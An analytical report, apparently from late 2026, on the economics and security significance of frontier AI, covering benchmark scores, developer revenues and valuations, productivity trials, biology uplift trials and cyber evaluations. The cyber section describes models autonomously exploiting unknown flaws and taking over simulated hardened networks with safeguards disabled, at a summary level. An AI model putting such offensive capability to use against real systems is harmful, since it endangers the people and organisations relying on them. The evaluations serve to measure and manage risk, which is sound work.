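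The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks enthusiasts have drawn the wrong conclusion from the hard problems. In *OpenAI’s amazing — but vastly oversold — new model Astra*, he accuses them of a fallacy of composition, inferring that a whole system is generally intelligent because a few parts are brilliant. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he expects the best results in fields where a computer can check the answer, and many problems with open-ended work. His point about the fallacy is sound, but how much it matters depends on whether models can also handle tasks unlike those they trained on.

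ARC-AGI-3 puts a model into unfamiliar games without telling it the rules or the goal, and scores how efficiently it acts compared with people. GPT-6.2 Astra's score depends heavily on the setup. Faisal reports 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on an adapted one.

A game can take hundreds of moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard setup carries forward only the notes the model writes. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long histories. The earlier GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on the adapted one. The gap was wider at its low reasoning setting, where it scored 17.5% and 98.0%.

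The higher score should be taken seriously, because the adapter supplies memory but no knowledge of the games. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* says the company uses the same two features in ChatGPT and in its coding product. A person would also do badly if someone wiped their memory after every move and left them only a notepad. But ARC Prize has a reasonable case for keeping the standard setup, since it gives every company's model the same conditions and a truly general system ought to manage with its own notes. The choice of setup also affects rankings. On the standard setup, Claude Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra, with a score of 81.2% in Faisal's account.

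The adapted score seems more relevant for predicting economic use, because customers buy a model together with its software. It also shows how much of a model's apparent generality can come from complementary inventions. Neither score settles Marcus's worry about open-ended work because, as ARC Prize itself says, the games have fixed mechanics and clear goals, unlike much of the real world.

Weaker models show much larger gaps between kinds of task. In ARC Prize's results, Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on the static puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests models in changing environments. The setup might explain part of the difference, but hardly all of it. A buyer who had seen only the ARC-AGI-2 score would have badly overestimated how well the model copes with such environments.

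### The model, machine learning or computing?

Much of the argument over whether AI is a general-purpose technology is about which technology people mean by "AI". The narrowest candidate is a single model such as GPT-6.2 Astra, which is a poor fit for the term because a released model has fixed parameters and its maker replaces it within months, so it can't keep improving for long. The serious candidates are language models as a class, machine learning as a whole, and computing.

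Goldfarb and colleagues argued that machine learning as a whole is probably a general-purpose technology. Eloundou and colleagues went further and said that language models qualify on their own. Their evidence was mostly about how widely the models could be used, and they admitted that the other criteria were harder to evaluate so early. The case is stronger now because models are faster, there is a record of actual use, and people have built inventions on top of them.

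The opposing argument is that language models are one of the inventions that computing prompted. They run in ordinary data centres and reach people through existing phones and office software. On this view, they extend a decades-old general-purpose technology, much as the electric motor extended electricity. This is true as history, but a technology can grow out of one general-purpose technology and become another. Machine learning is a narrower category than computing but a broader one than language models. It includes a bank's fraud detector, which can't draft a letter, so evidence that banks use machine learning is a poor guide to how they will use a language model.

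How quickly we should expect AI to spread depends on whether we treat computing as a whole or language models as the general-purpose technology. If it is computing, firms have already done much of the slow work by digitising their records and connecting their offices, and AI could spread quickly over that base. If language models are a new general-purpose technology, the process began only a few years ago and most of the reorganisation is still to come. Both views can be partly right, because a firm with good digital records can start using a model this week and still need years to redesign its work around it.

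Who can control the technology also depends on how broadly it is defined. A developer can restrict access to its best model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. No company can restrict machine learning in this way, because its basic methods are public. Restrictions on computing in general would affect hospitals and payroll systems as well as AI laboratories. Language models as a class fall in between, since a few companies control the best ones but open-weight models have many of the same uses.

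## How much is frontier AI worth, and how is that measured?

When a housing association uses a model to draft a letter to a tenant, several parties benefit. The developer may earn a few cents and pay some of that to the cloud company that runs the model. The housing association saves part of an officer's morning, and the tenant gets an answer sooner. Economists and investors each measure some of these gains, but their measures overlap, so adding them would count some of the value twice.

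### Revenue and margins

Developers' revenue is the narrowest measure and the easiest to find. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up about 47% from the second quarter and roughly twelve times as much as a year earlier. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, reports that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the same quarter.

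These totals probably overstate the gap between the companies, because the companies count sales through partners differently. Suppose a customer buys $100 of AI through a cloud company that keeps $20. Anthropic would record $100 of revenue and treat the $20 as a cost. Under the method OpenAI uses for some partner sales, revenue would be $80. The difference matters a good deal for Anthropic because nearly half its revenue comes through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*).

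Companies also quote annualised revenue, which scales a short recent period up to a full year. Sacra's investor profile *Anthropic* estimates the company's annualised revenue at $80 billion by the end of October, whereas four times its third-quarter revenue is $68 billion. The higher figure is reasonable if growth continues, but no one has received that money. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave an annualised figure of about $50 billion in October, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month before.

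Profit is harder to measure than revenue. For the third quarter, Anthropic reported a net loss of $23.3 billion, an operating loss of $567 million and an adjusted operating margin of 15%, or a profit of about $2.5 billion. Most of the net loss came from notes that investors can convert into shares. The notes rose in value as Anthropic did, and accounting rules treat that rise as a loss. The operating loss is a better guide to whether selling AI is currently profitable. The adjusted margin excludes charitable contributions and pay in shares, even though pay in shares is a real cost of employing researchers. OpenAI is much further from profit. Its adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion, which means it spent about $2.09 for every dollar it took in.

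Revenue overstates what a developer adds to national output, because statisticians subtract whatever a firm buys from other firms. Sacra puts Anthropic's computing and infrastructure expense for the quarter at $9.9 billion. Subtracting that from revenue leaves about $7.1 billion, and Anthropic's other purchases would reduce it further. Some of the revenue may not reflect a social gain, since Anthropic estimates that 5–7% of it came from customers it later found to be breaking its rules. But revenue also leaves out free use and externalities such as the FFmpeg repair.

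### Company valuations

A company's valuation is what investors would pay today for its future profits. Sacra's history of Anthropic's funding shows a valuation of $61.5 billion in March 2025, $380 billion in February 2026 and $965 billion in May. In November Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time, at $83 each, which valued it at $1.5 trillion, according to AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026).

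The $1.5 trillion price makes sense only if profits grow enormously. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic takes in $68 billion a year. A generous measure of its current profit is 15% of that, or about $10 billion, so buyers paid almost 150 times profit. If they eventually value the company at 25 times its yearly profit, Anthropic would need to earn $60 billion a year to justify the same price. At the same 15% margin, that would take $400 billion of revenue, about six times the present level.

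Investors disagree widely about whether this will happen. On their first day of trading, Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 and rose as high as $114.99, briefly valuing the company at more than $2 trillion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). They closed at just over $97 (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). Investors are unlikely to have learned enough about the usefulness of AI in those few hours to explain a swing of some $300 billion.

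Valuations are also more informative for some developers than for others. Google's models are a small part of a company that earns most of its money elsewhere, so nobody can work out their value from its share price.

### What users would need to give it up

Most people who use chatbots pay nothing for them. Economists try to measure what these people gain by estimating consumer surplus, which is the value of a product to its users minus what they pay.

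Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, surveyed 1,908 American users in March 2026. They offered each person a single sum, chosen at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500, to go without all AI chatbots for a month. The share of people who refuse at each price gives a demand curve, and the area under the curve is the average value per user. This came to $124.50 a month. With 115.3 million users aged 18 to 64, the yearly total is

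$124.50 × 115.3 million × 12 = $172 billion.

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* gives the newest estimate, $183 billion for July 2026, up 58% from a year earlier. Value per user fell slightly after March, so the growth since then came from new users.

A fairly small group has a large effect on these totals. The median user in March would have given up chatbots for about $11 a month, less than a tenth of the average. About 12% of people refused even $500, and the calculation counts their value as exactly $500, so they contribute about $60 (0.12 × $500) of the $124.50 average. Some of them may depend on AI for their living and value it at thousands of dollars, which would make $172 billion too low. Others may have refused $500 because the question was hypothetical and they gave up no real money by refusing.

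The offer also covered every AI tool at once, whereas somebody who lost only ChatGPT could quickly switch to Gemini. The surplus that depends on any one company is therefore far smaller than the surplus from chatbots in general, and no company could charge its users an average of anything close to $124.50 a month.

The survey leaves out employers' gains and doesn't subtract harms to others. It includes people who value AI because it helps them at work, so some of the $183 billion overlaps with the productivity gains that trials measure.

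### Productivity in controlled trials

The cleanest way to test whether AI makes people more productive is to randomly choose who may use it, or for which tasks. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, ran such a trial with 16 experienced open-source programmers between February and June 2025. The programmers chose 246 tasks from projects they already worked on, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. Domenic, a participant who worked on a browser project called jsdom, gives a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 40% longer.

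The developers themselves believed AI had made them about 20% faster. That is a good reason to be wary of surveys that ask workers how much time AI saves them, including those businesses use to justify buying it.

METR started a second trial in August 2025, with more developers and newer tools. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, calculates that AI sped up work in this sample by 6%. METR calls the new data unreliable, mainly because more developers had declined to join a study that required them to do some tasks without AI. Those who took part were probably the ones AI helped least, so the true speed-up was probably larger. METR thinks developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data only "very weak evidence" for the size of the change (quoted in Birchtree, *An update from the study that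 said devs were actually slower*).

AI has done better in trials with less expert workers. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Gálvez and Lombardi (2026) gave 1,174 adults aged 25 to 45 a realistic business problem, rewarded good answers, and gave a randomly chosen group an AI assistant. AI improved performance at every level of education, and by substantially more for people with less of it. Differences in skill still showed when everyone then did a further exercise without AI, so the assistant hadn't made the less educated participants equally capable on their own.

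Besides education, skill at using AI can affect who benefits from it. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand and Idan, 2026), participants taught themselves a technical subject with either a language model or ordinary materials. Those with the model performed better on average, but people who were poor at questioning it and checking its answers gained little or did worse. Prior knowledge and university grades did not predict who would gain.

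These results are reasonably consistent if AI helps most where a worker lacks knowledge that the model has. METR's programmers knew their projects well, so the model had less to offer and they spent time correcting it. Neither result represents the whole workforce, and the METR figures come from models that are now far behind the frontier. Trials also measure only a task or an exercise, while a company gains only if it uses the time saved for something else.

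### Tests of whole paid jobs

*Remote Labor Index* (2025) sets a harder test, in which an AI agent has to complete a whole freelance project by itself. It covers 240 projects in 23 fields, such as architecture, video animation and data analysis. Human judges compare each result with a paid professional's work, and the agent passes if a reasonable client would find its version at least as good.

According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the benchmark's projects represent over 6,000 hours of professional work. The Decoder gives their combined price as $144,000, so an average project took about 25 hours and paid $600. In October 2025, the best agent completed six projects (2.5%) to the required standard. By July 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 16.1%, or about 39 projects, compared with 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Some of the improvement came from better software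 around the models, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

The strict pass mark understates economic value. If an agent designs a good flat but puts one door in the wrong place, the project fails, though an architect could fix the door in minutes and save most of the 25 hours. But the projects are easier than many jobs in one respect. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the work in such tests is well defined and fairly self-contained. An employee often has to find out what the client wants, remember what went wrong last time and get a colleague to agree to the plan. So a score of 100% would not mean that AI could completely replace freelancers. The July score is also out of date as a measure of the frontier, because Anthropic has since released newer versions of Fable.

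### From tasks to national output

In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu used results about individual tasks to forecast AI's effect on the whole US economy. He relied on Hulten's theorem, according to which a cost saving in one part of the economy raises total factor productivity by roughly that saving times the part's share of output. Total factor productivity is the output a country gets from a given amount of labour and capital.

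The calculation has four steps:

1. Tasks that AI could do or speed up make up about 19.9% of the economy. Acemoglu based this on the exposure scores of Eloundou and colleagues.
2. Firms will find it worthwhile to use AI for about 23% of those tasks within ten years. The affected share is therefore 0.199 × 0.23 = 0.046.
3. Early trials suggest that AI cuts the labour cost of a task by 27%. Labour is a little over half of total cost, so the total saving is 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.144.
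4. The productivity gain is 0.046 × 0.144 = 0.0066, or 0.66% over ten years.

This is less than 0.07% a year, which would barely show up in national statistics. Acemoglu thought even 0.66% was probably too high. As ICLE's *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* explains, he separated tasks whose results are easy to check from those that need judgement about a particular situation. The early trials mostly tested the first kind, and he expected AI to save less on the second.

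Changing the inputs one at a time shows how far they affect the answer:

| Version | Exposed tasks | Share of those where firms use AI | Labour cost saved | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, 2024 | 19.9% | 23% | 27% | 0.66% |
| More exposed tasks | 47% | 23% | 27% | 1.6% |
| Wider use as well | 47% | 50% | 27% | 3.4% |
| Larger savings as well | 47% | 50% | 50% | 6.3% |
| Wide use, small savings | 47% | 50% | 6% | 0.75% |

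The 47% is the share of tasks that Eloundou's human raters thought AI could do in half the time with suitable software. It is only a rough substitute for Acemoglu's figure because it doesn't weight tasks by their value. Models have improved so much since 2023, though, that it no longer looks unreasonably high. The 50% for use is a guess about the mid-2030s. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a survey in which 38.3% of US workers used language models in December 2025, up from 30.1% a year earlier, but using a model at all is much less than using it for every suitable task. The 50% saving matches the raters' threshold, and the 6% is the speed-up in METR's second trial.

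The gain in the fourth row is 9.5 times Acemoglu's. The larger share of affected tasks (exposure and use together) accounts for a factor of 5.1, and the larger saving per task for a factor of 1.9. People with higher forecasts therefore disagree with Acemoglu mainly about how much of the economy's work AI will affect. ICLE also lists task share and adoption among the main causes of disagreement, along with complementary investment, such as new software and retraining. But if AI saves only 6% on the average task, as in the last row, even very wide use gives about the same gain as Acemoglu's estimate.

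Acemoglu's estimate of the share of tasks already looks too cautious. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite estimates that generative AI supports between 1% and 7% of work hours in the United States. Acemoglu's 4.6% for the end of a decade is already inside that range, and it would be surprising if use stopped growing now. An hour with AI support isn't necessarily an hour in which AI saves 27% of the cost, so this doesn't show that the 0.66% productivity gain has already arrived.

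Some leaders of AI companies expect much more than anything in the table. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a paper from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), mentions forecasts of 10–20% economic growth a year. Even if firms used AI for every task in the economy, Acemoglu's 14.4% saving would raise productivity by 14.4% once, or about 1.4% a year for ten years. Growth of 10–20% would need far larger savings, or gains that his formula leaves out. The formula adds up savings on work that people already do, so a new drug or a faster rate of invention barely affects the result. That omission seemed harmless in 2024, but it is a more serious weakness now that models produce new mathematics, although a proof adds nothing to output until somebody uses it.

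National statistics don't yet show clearly whether AI is raising productivity. Stanford's Brynjolfsson, who also co-founded an AI consulting firm, argued in early 2026 that it is (The Decoder, *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity*). Officials had revised US job growth down by about 403,000, while output grew by 3.7% in the fourth quarter of 2025, which implies more output per worker. But the data are noisy, and spending on data centres raises output even if AI doesn't make office workers more productive. The economist Imas found no sign of AI in the national figures when he began his review, *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, but changed his mind in March 2026 after the revisions. A small effect so far would also be weak evidence that the effect will stay small, because firms usually take years to reorganise around a new technology.

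### Who keeps the gains

CNAS divides the industry into infrastructure (chips, data centres and cloud services), models and applications. Chip makers have the clearest profits so far. Companies that make models and applications are still looking for a dependable way to earn money.

Anthropic spent about 58 cents of every dollar of revenue on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, up from about 48 cents in the second. Nolan reports that the company attributes the increase to computing capacity bought under short-term commitments, which costs significantly more than capacity under its multi-year deals. OpenAI's reported accounts for 2025 show a similar dependence on suppliers of computing. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, gives revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, close to half of which went to Microsoft. Cloud companies spend much of this money on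 chips and other equipment, which make up around 80% of a data centre's cost, according to Tully (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*.

Application builders buy models from developers that may also compete with them. Sacra describes how Spellbook, which makes contract-review software, moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched its own legal product. The coding company Cursor built one of its models on Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5. Both cases suggest that builders can protect themselves as long as they have another model to switch to, and that their ability to switch keeps developers' prices down.

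A very valuable service can earn its developer almost nothing. Suppose a law firm would pay up to $100 for a model to review a contract, and the computing costs $5. If only one developer has a good enough model, it can charge nearly $100 and keep almost all the gain. If two developers have equally good models, they will undercut each other until the price falls towards $5. The review is still worth $100 to the law firm, which now gains nearly $95. Each developer then earns almost nothing towards the cost of training its model, so both may lose money even though society gains a lot from the service.

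Law firms also compete with each other, so if all of them can review contracts for $5, they will have to cut their fees, and much of the $95 will go to their clients. A developer can keep more of the gain if its model is clearly better. If the rival's model makes mistakes that cost the firm $30 on average, the better developer can charge about $35. Developers therefore have a strong reason to keep spending on frontier models, and their profits depend on how quickly rivals and open-weight models catch up.

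In a sign of this pressure, Anthropic says that price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Its customers kept that money and got the same service.

Historical evidence suggests that customers usually get most of the value of new technology. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators captured about 3% of the social gains from major technological advances in the second half of the twentieth century. For generative AI, Collis compared a US consumer surplus of $97 billion in 2024 with revenue of about $7 billion, which puts users' share of the combined total at about 93%.

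That share has probably fallen since. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared their $172 billion with $14.2 billion of worldwide consumer revenue for 2025, a figure forecast in July of that year. OpenAI alone now takes in $10 billion a quarter, though most of its sales are to businesses, and nobody has measured business customers' surplus in the same way. Users still seem to get much more than they pay for, but 93% is too precise and too old to describe the market at the end of 2026.

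### Market prices as evidence

Technology companies are spending as if they expect large profits. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026) reports that Amazon plans to spend about $220 billion in 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. Those plans total up to $740 billion. Tom's Hardware puts the 2025 total at about $410 billion. These figures are costs, so they measure what well-informed companies are willing to bet on AI, not what it is worth. Some of the spending may be defensive, because a cloud company that runs short of chips could permanently lose customers to its rivals.

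Many of these bets are hard to undo. Nolan reports that Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing, and Sacra expects about half of that spending to come before 2031. Tully examined contracts worth $630 billion and found that Anthropic could not cancel 70% of them by value, so it will have to pay for those even if demand is lower than expected.

Investors became less confident in the autumn. On 5 November 2026 the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5%, to about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*. An index of chip makers lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St. Anthropic's shares still rose on their first day of trading, when US indexes were, according to Stan, at seven-month lows.

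Share prices can fall without AI becoming less useful. In this case, Reuters reported in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (November 2026) that investors were worried about financing and returns, and about whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow the building of data centres. A local ban on data centres would hurt a chip maker without making any existing model worse at reviewing contracts. Share prices can even move in the opposite direction from social value. If running frontier models became 90% cheaper, users would benefit greatly, but companies that had just bought expensive chips might lose a lot of money.

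Prices are better evidence about whether investors will keep funding the build-out, and on that question the warnings deserve more weight. Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026) reports that in late November the Bank described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". The largest cloud companies were on course to issue more than $300 billion of bonds during the year. Google's dealings with Anthropic are an example of circular financing. Google has invested in Anthropic, which has agreed to pay Google at least $121 billion for computing, by Sacra's account. Money can then appear as an investment for one company and as sales for another before any outside customer has paid anything.

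Borrowing also changes who suffers if the forecasts are wrong. Shareholders bear most of the loss when they pay for a data centre that nobody needs, but if the company borrows to build it, the loss can reach pension funds and banks, and through them people who have never used a chatbot. A new owner could then buy the building and its chips cheaply and offer computing at a lower price. Railway passengers similarly benefited from lines whose original investors had lost their money.

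## How is the military and security significance of AI models judged?

A model can matter to a country's security because its armed forces and spies use it, because criminals or terrorists use it, or because it gradually makes the country stronger or weaker than its rivals through science and industry. The evidence differs in each case. Contracts and press reports show some of what states do with AI, and researchers can study misuse with tests and experiments. Effects on national power take years to appear, so writers on the subject rely mostly on history and informed opinion.

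### What armed forces buy and use

In the summer of 2025 the US Department of Defense awarded OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each to develop prototypes for military and administrative work. That December it opened GenAI.mil, a website where its staff can use commercial models, starting with Google's Gemini. A large army has a lot of office work, from maintenance schedules to personnel files, so a model that speeds this up is worth buying. Unlike faster office work, the NSA's reported use of Mythos Preview for hacking directly changes what the US can do to an enemy.

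Spending is a poor measure of the difference. The four contracts allow at most $800 million in total, which is less than Anthropic took in during an average week of the third quarter of 2026. One licence used by a good hacking team could still matter more than thousands used in a payroll office. An army can also use an open-weight model without paying its developer. Reuters reported in 2025 that Chinese military tenders mentioned DeepSeek, which releases such models.

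Much of the AI that armies use in combat isn't frontier AI. A drone's guidance software might recognise a vehicle in the camera image and steer towards it after jamming has cut the link to the pilot. The software has to run on a small, cheap chip and react many times a second, which suits a narrow vision system and rules out a large language model. In 2025 Auterion agreed to supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits under a Pentagon contract of about $50 million, or roughly $1,500 a kit. The success of such drones is evidence about narrow AI and cheap hardware, but little evidence about models like Mythos.

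The border is becoming less clear, though. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), in *AI and International Security*, observe that specialised functions are giving way to more general systems. A general model can write a drone's guidance code or plan its route, and so contribute to a strike without running on the drone.

### Testing for misuse

The simplest way to study misuse is a capability test, in which the tester gives a model questions or tasks and marks the results. A high score doesn't show how much more an attacker could do with the model than without it. He might have found the same answer in a textbook, or he might have the right answer and still contaminate his cell cultures. An uplift trial measures how much the model helps by giving it to a randomly chosen group and comparing their results with those of a control group who have only their other tools.

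By 2025 frontier models were outscoring experts on written tests of laboratory planning and troubleshooting. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether such models helped beginners in a real laboratory in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with minimal laboratory experience. For eight weeks, 77 of them could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet.

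Participants worked independently in a fully equipped laboratory over 39 four-hour sessions. They received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus that is not known to cause disease. Together, these tasks represent building a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

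Four people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%), a difference far from statistically significant. The AI group did better at cell culture, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3% of the control group. That gap fell just short of significance overall but was significant among the 128 participants who attended nearly every session.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a useful amount of help from AI. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish. At the rates they saw, a trial of this size would detect a doubling of the odds of success only about 36% of the time. They also pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may therefore have made no difference, or even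 slightly reduced success, but a tenfold effect looks very unlikely. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, which suggests that the models helped people to start and make progress more than to finish.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board. The funders had no authority over the design, and the team registered its main outcome in advance. The team lowered the pass mark for virus production after the work ended, but before anyone knew which group had done better.

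Later models may help more. The trial began with models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Opus 4, which are now far behind the frontier. These models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Such errors were part of what held participants back, and a more accurate model would make fewer of them. How participants used the models also mattered. About 40% of the AI group never showed a model a photograph of their work, and people may get better at using models as they become familiar with them. Software that connects a model to automated equipment could also remove some of the manual work.

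Other obstacles could last longer. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because sterile technique is easier to copy from a video than to learn from text. The trial was also easier than a real attempt for reasons unrelated to the model, since it supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks. Completing every task therefore did not show that a participant could build a virus from scratch.

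### From evidence to thresholds

Developers use results like these to decide when a model needs stronger protection. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with published policies on severe risks. Nine of the policies set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the company promises extra safeguards. These thresholds most often cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research.

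The companies' biological thresholds are worded similarly but use different comparisons. In the versions METR collected, a model meets OpenAI's "High" threshold if it gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind compares the expected harm with a world without generative AI. Anthropic's threshold is met if a model can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, with no stated baseline. Hong's control group, which had the internet of 2025 but no language models, comes close to Google DeepMind's baseline. None of the three thresholds defines how large a meaningful or significant effect is, so two companies could reasonably disagree about whether a 1.4-fold improvement is enough.

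A threshold announcement is therefore partly a decision about how much risk to accept. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber abilities in its unreleased model Astra. A model meets that threshold if it can develop working attacks on unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human intervention, or if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target given only a high-level goal. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, and Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that the company delayed the release.

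"Cannot rule out" is a much lower bar than "has shown", which is sensible for a safety policy but makes such an announcement weaker evidence of a model's ability than it sounds. OpenAI later concluded that Astra did meet the threshold, the first of its models to do so, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s Astra becomes its first AI model with critical hacking abilities*.

### Cyberattacks

Cyber ability is easier to test than biological ability because the whole attack can take place inside a computer, where the tester can watch it. An attacker has to find a flaw and then develop an exploit, a way to use the flaw to their advantage. Claims about AI hacking often fail to distinguish finding a flaw from exploiting it.

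In April 2026, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic's model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Some of the company's engineers with no formal security training asked the model for a working attack in the evening and had one the next morning.

Carlini and colleagues also ran the older Opus 4.6 on the same flaws in the Firefox browser. It produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced one 181 times. Outside evidence also indicates that exploitation improved sharply. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cyber tests, mostly of exploit development, and put Mythos Preview seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with an uncertainty range of three to thirteen months.

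The evidence about finding flaws is more mixed. Twenty-one organisations recorded 142% more serious flaws in April than their 2025 baseline, and 262% more in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits to the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, heavily audited software that its maintainers had already checked with several AI tools. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* also shows that AI discoveries were rising rapidly before Mythos. An AI model first discovered an unknown flaw in 2024, and by early 2026 Opus 4.6 had found more than 500. Epoch AI concludes that Mythos's advantage in discovery probably lies in raising fewer false alarms and judging severity better, which still saves people a lot of time.

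*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, an independent study by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that the model solved 73% of expert-level hacking puzzles. No model could solve puzzles at that level before April 2025. The model was also the first to take over a simulated company network called The Last Ones, which requires a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It succeeded in three of ten attempts. However, the network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore drew conclusions only about small, weakly defended systems that an attacker has already entered.

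AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a second round of testing, in which a newer version of Mythos Preview took over the same network in six of ten attempts. Test results therefore apply only to the version tested, and several versions may share a name. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of task models could reliably complete, measured by the time human experts need, was doubling every 8 months, or growing about 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026, its estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months, or growth of about 5.9-fold a year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. Mythos solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, so the test could no longer measure the limit of its ability.

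AISI responded with a harder network, Zero Energy, which took five months to build and has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models broke into it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

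This result removes one of the main reservations about the April tests, because the target was hardened. It doesn't show that anybody with a subscription could do the same, since AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Open-weight models have no such dependable safeguards. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's finding that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months in cyber skills, though AISI warned that open-weight models might not match the latest jumps as quickly.

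GPT-6 Astra has limits even without safeguards. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models' security skills, reports that the model solved 39% of the company's hard challenges on real software and hardware but none of its elite ones. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 17% of the hard challenges. These results are consistent with OpenAI's "Critical" rating, since a model can meet that definition by attacking a hardened network and still fail against the most difficult individual products.

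These tests measure attack, but a model's effect on security also depends on defence. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to gain more than attackers in the long run, as they did from earlier tools that search software for crashes, but only after a rough transition, because finding flaws has become much faster than repairing them. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, maintainers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the potential flaws the model had found.

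### Slow effects on national power

AI could also shift power between countries without anyone using it as a weapon. Pruet and colleagues, who wrote their paper for OpenAI, compare it to the marine chronometer. Its makers meant it for merchant ships, but precise longitude soon let European navies reach countries that had been safe from them. The paper draws on interviews with senior national security figures, most of them American, and describes three pathways. For each it lists questions that nobody can yet answer:

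| Pathway | What could change | Main uncertainties |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence and force | Which attacks a state can carry out or prevent | How much AI speeds up military science; how far it lowers the cost of cyber, chemical and biological attacks; what would let it surpass human strategists |
| Resources of power | What a country needs in order to be strong | Whether computing becomes a decisive resource; how much of it important capabilities require; how fast costs fall |
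| Understanding of the environment | What a state can learn about rivals and hide from them | Whether AI can infer secrets from public facts; how far it shortens decisions; whether discoveries can happen unseen in a data centre |

Submarines are the paper's main example of the first pathway. Three NATO countries and Russia rely on missile submarines that an enemy can't find to guarantee that they could retaliate after a nuclear attack. If by 2030 AI made undersea sensing advance ten times as fast, the field would have made a century of progress at the old rate by 2040. The last of twelve planned American Columbia-class submarines would not yet have made its first deployment, and sensing would already be fifty years ahead of what its designers had expected it to face at the end of its service life.

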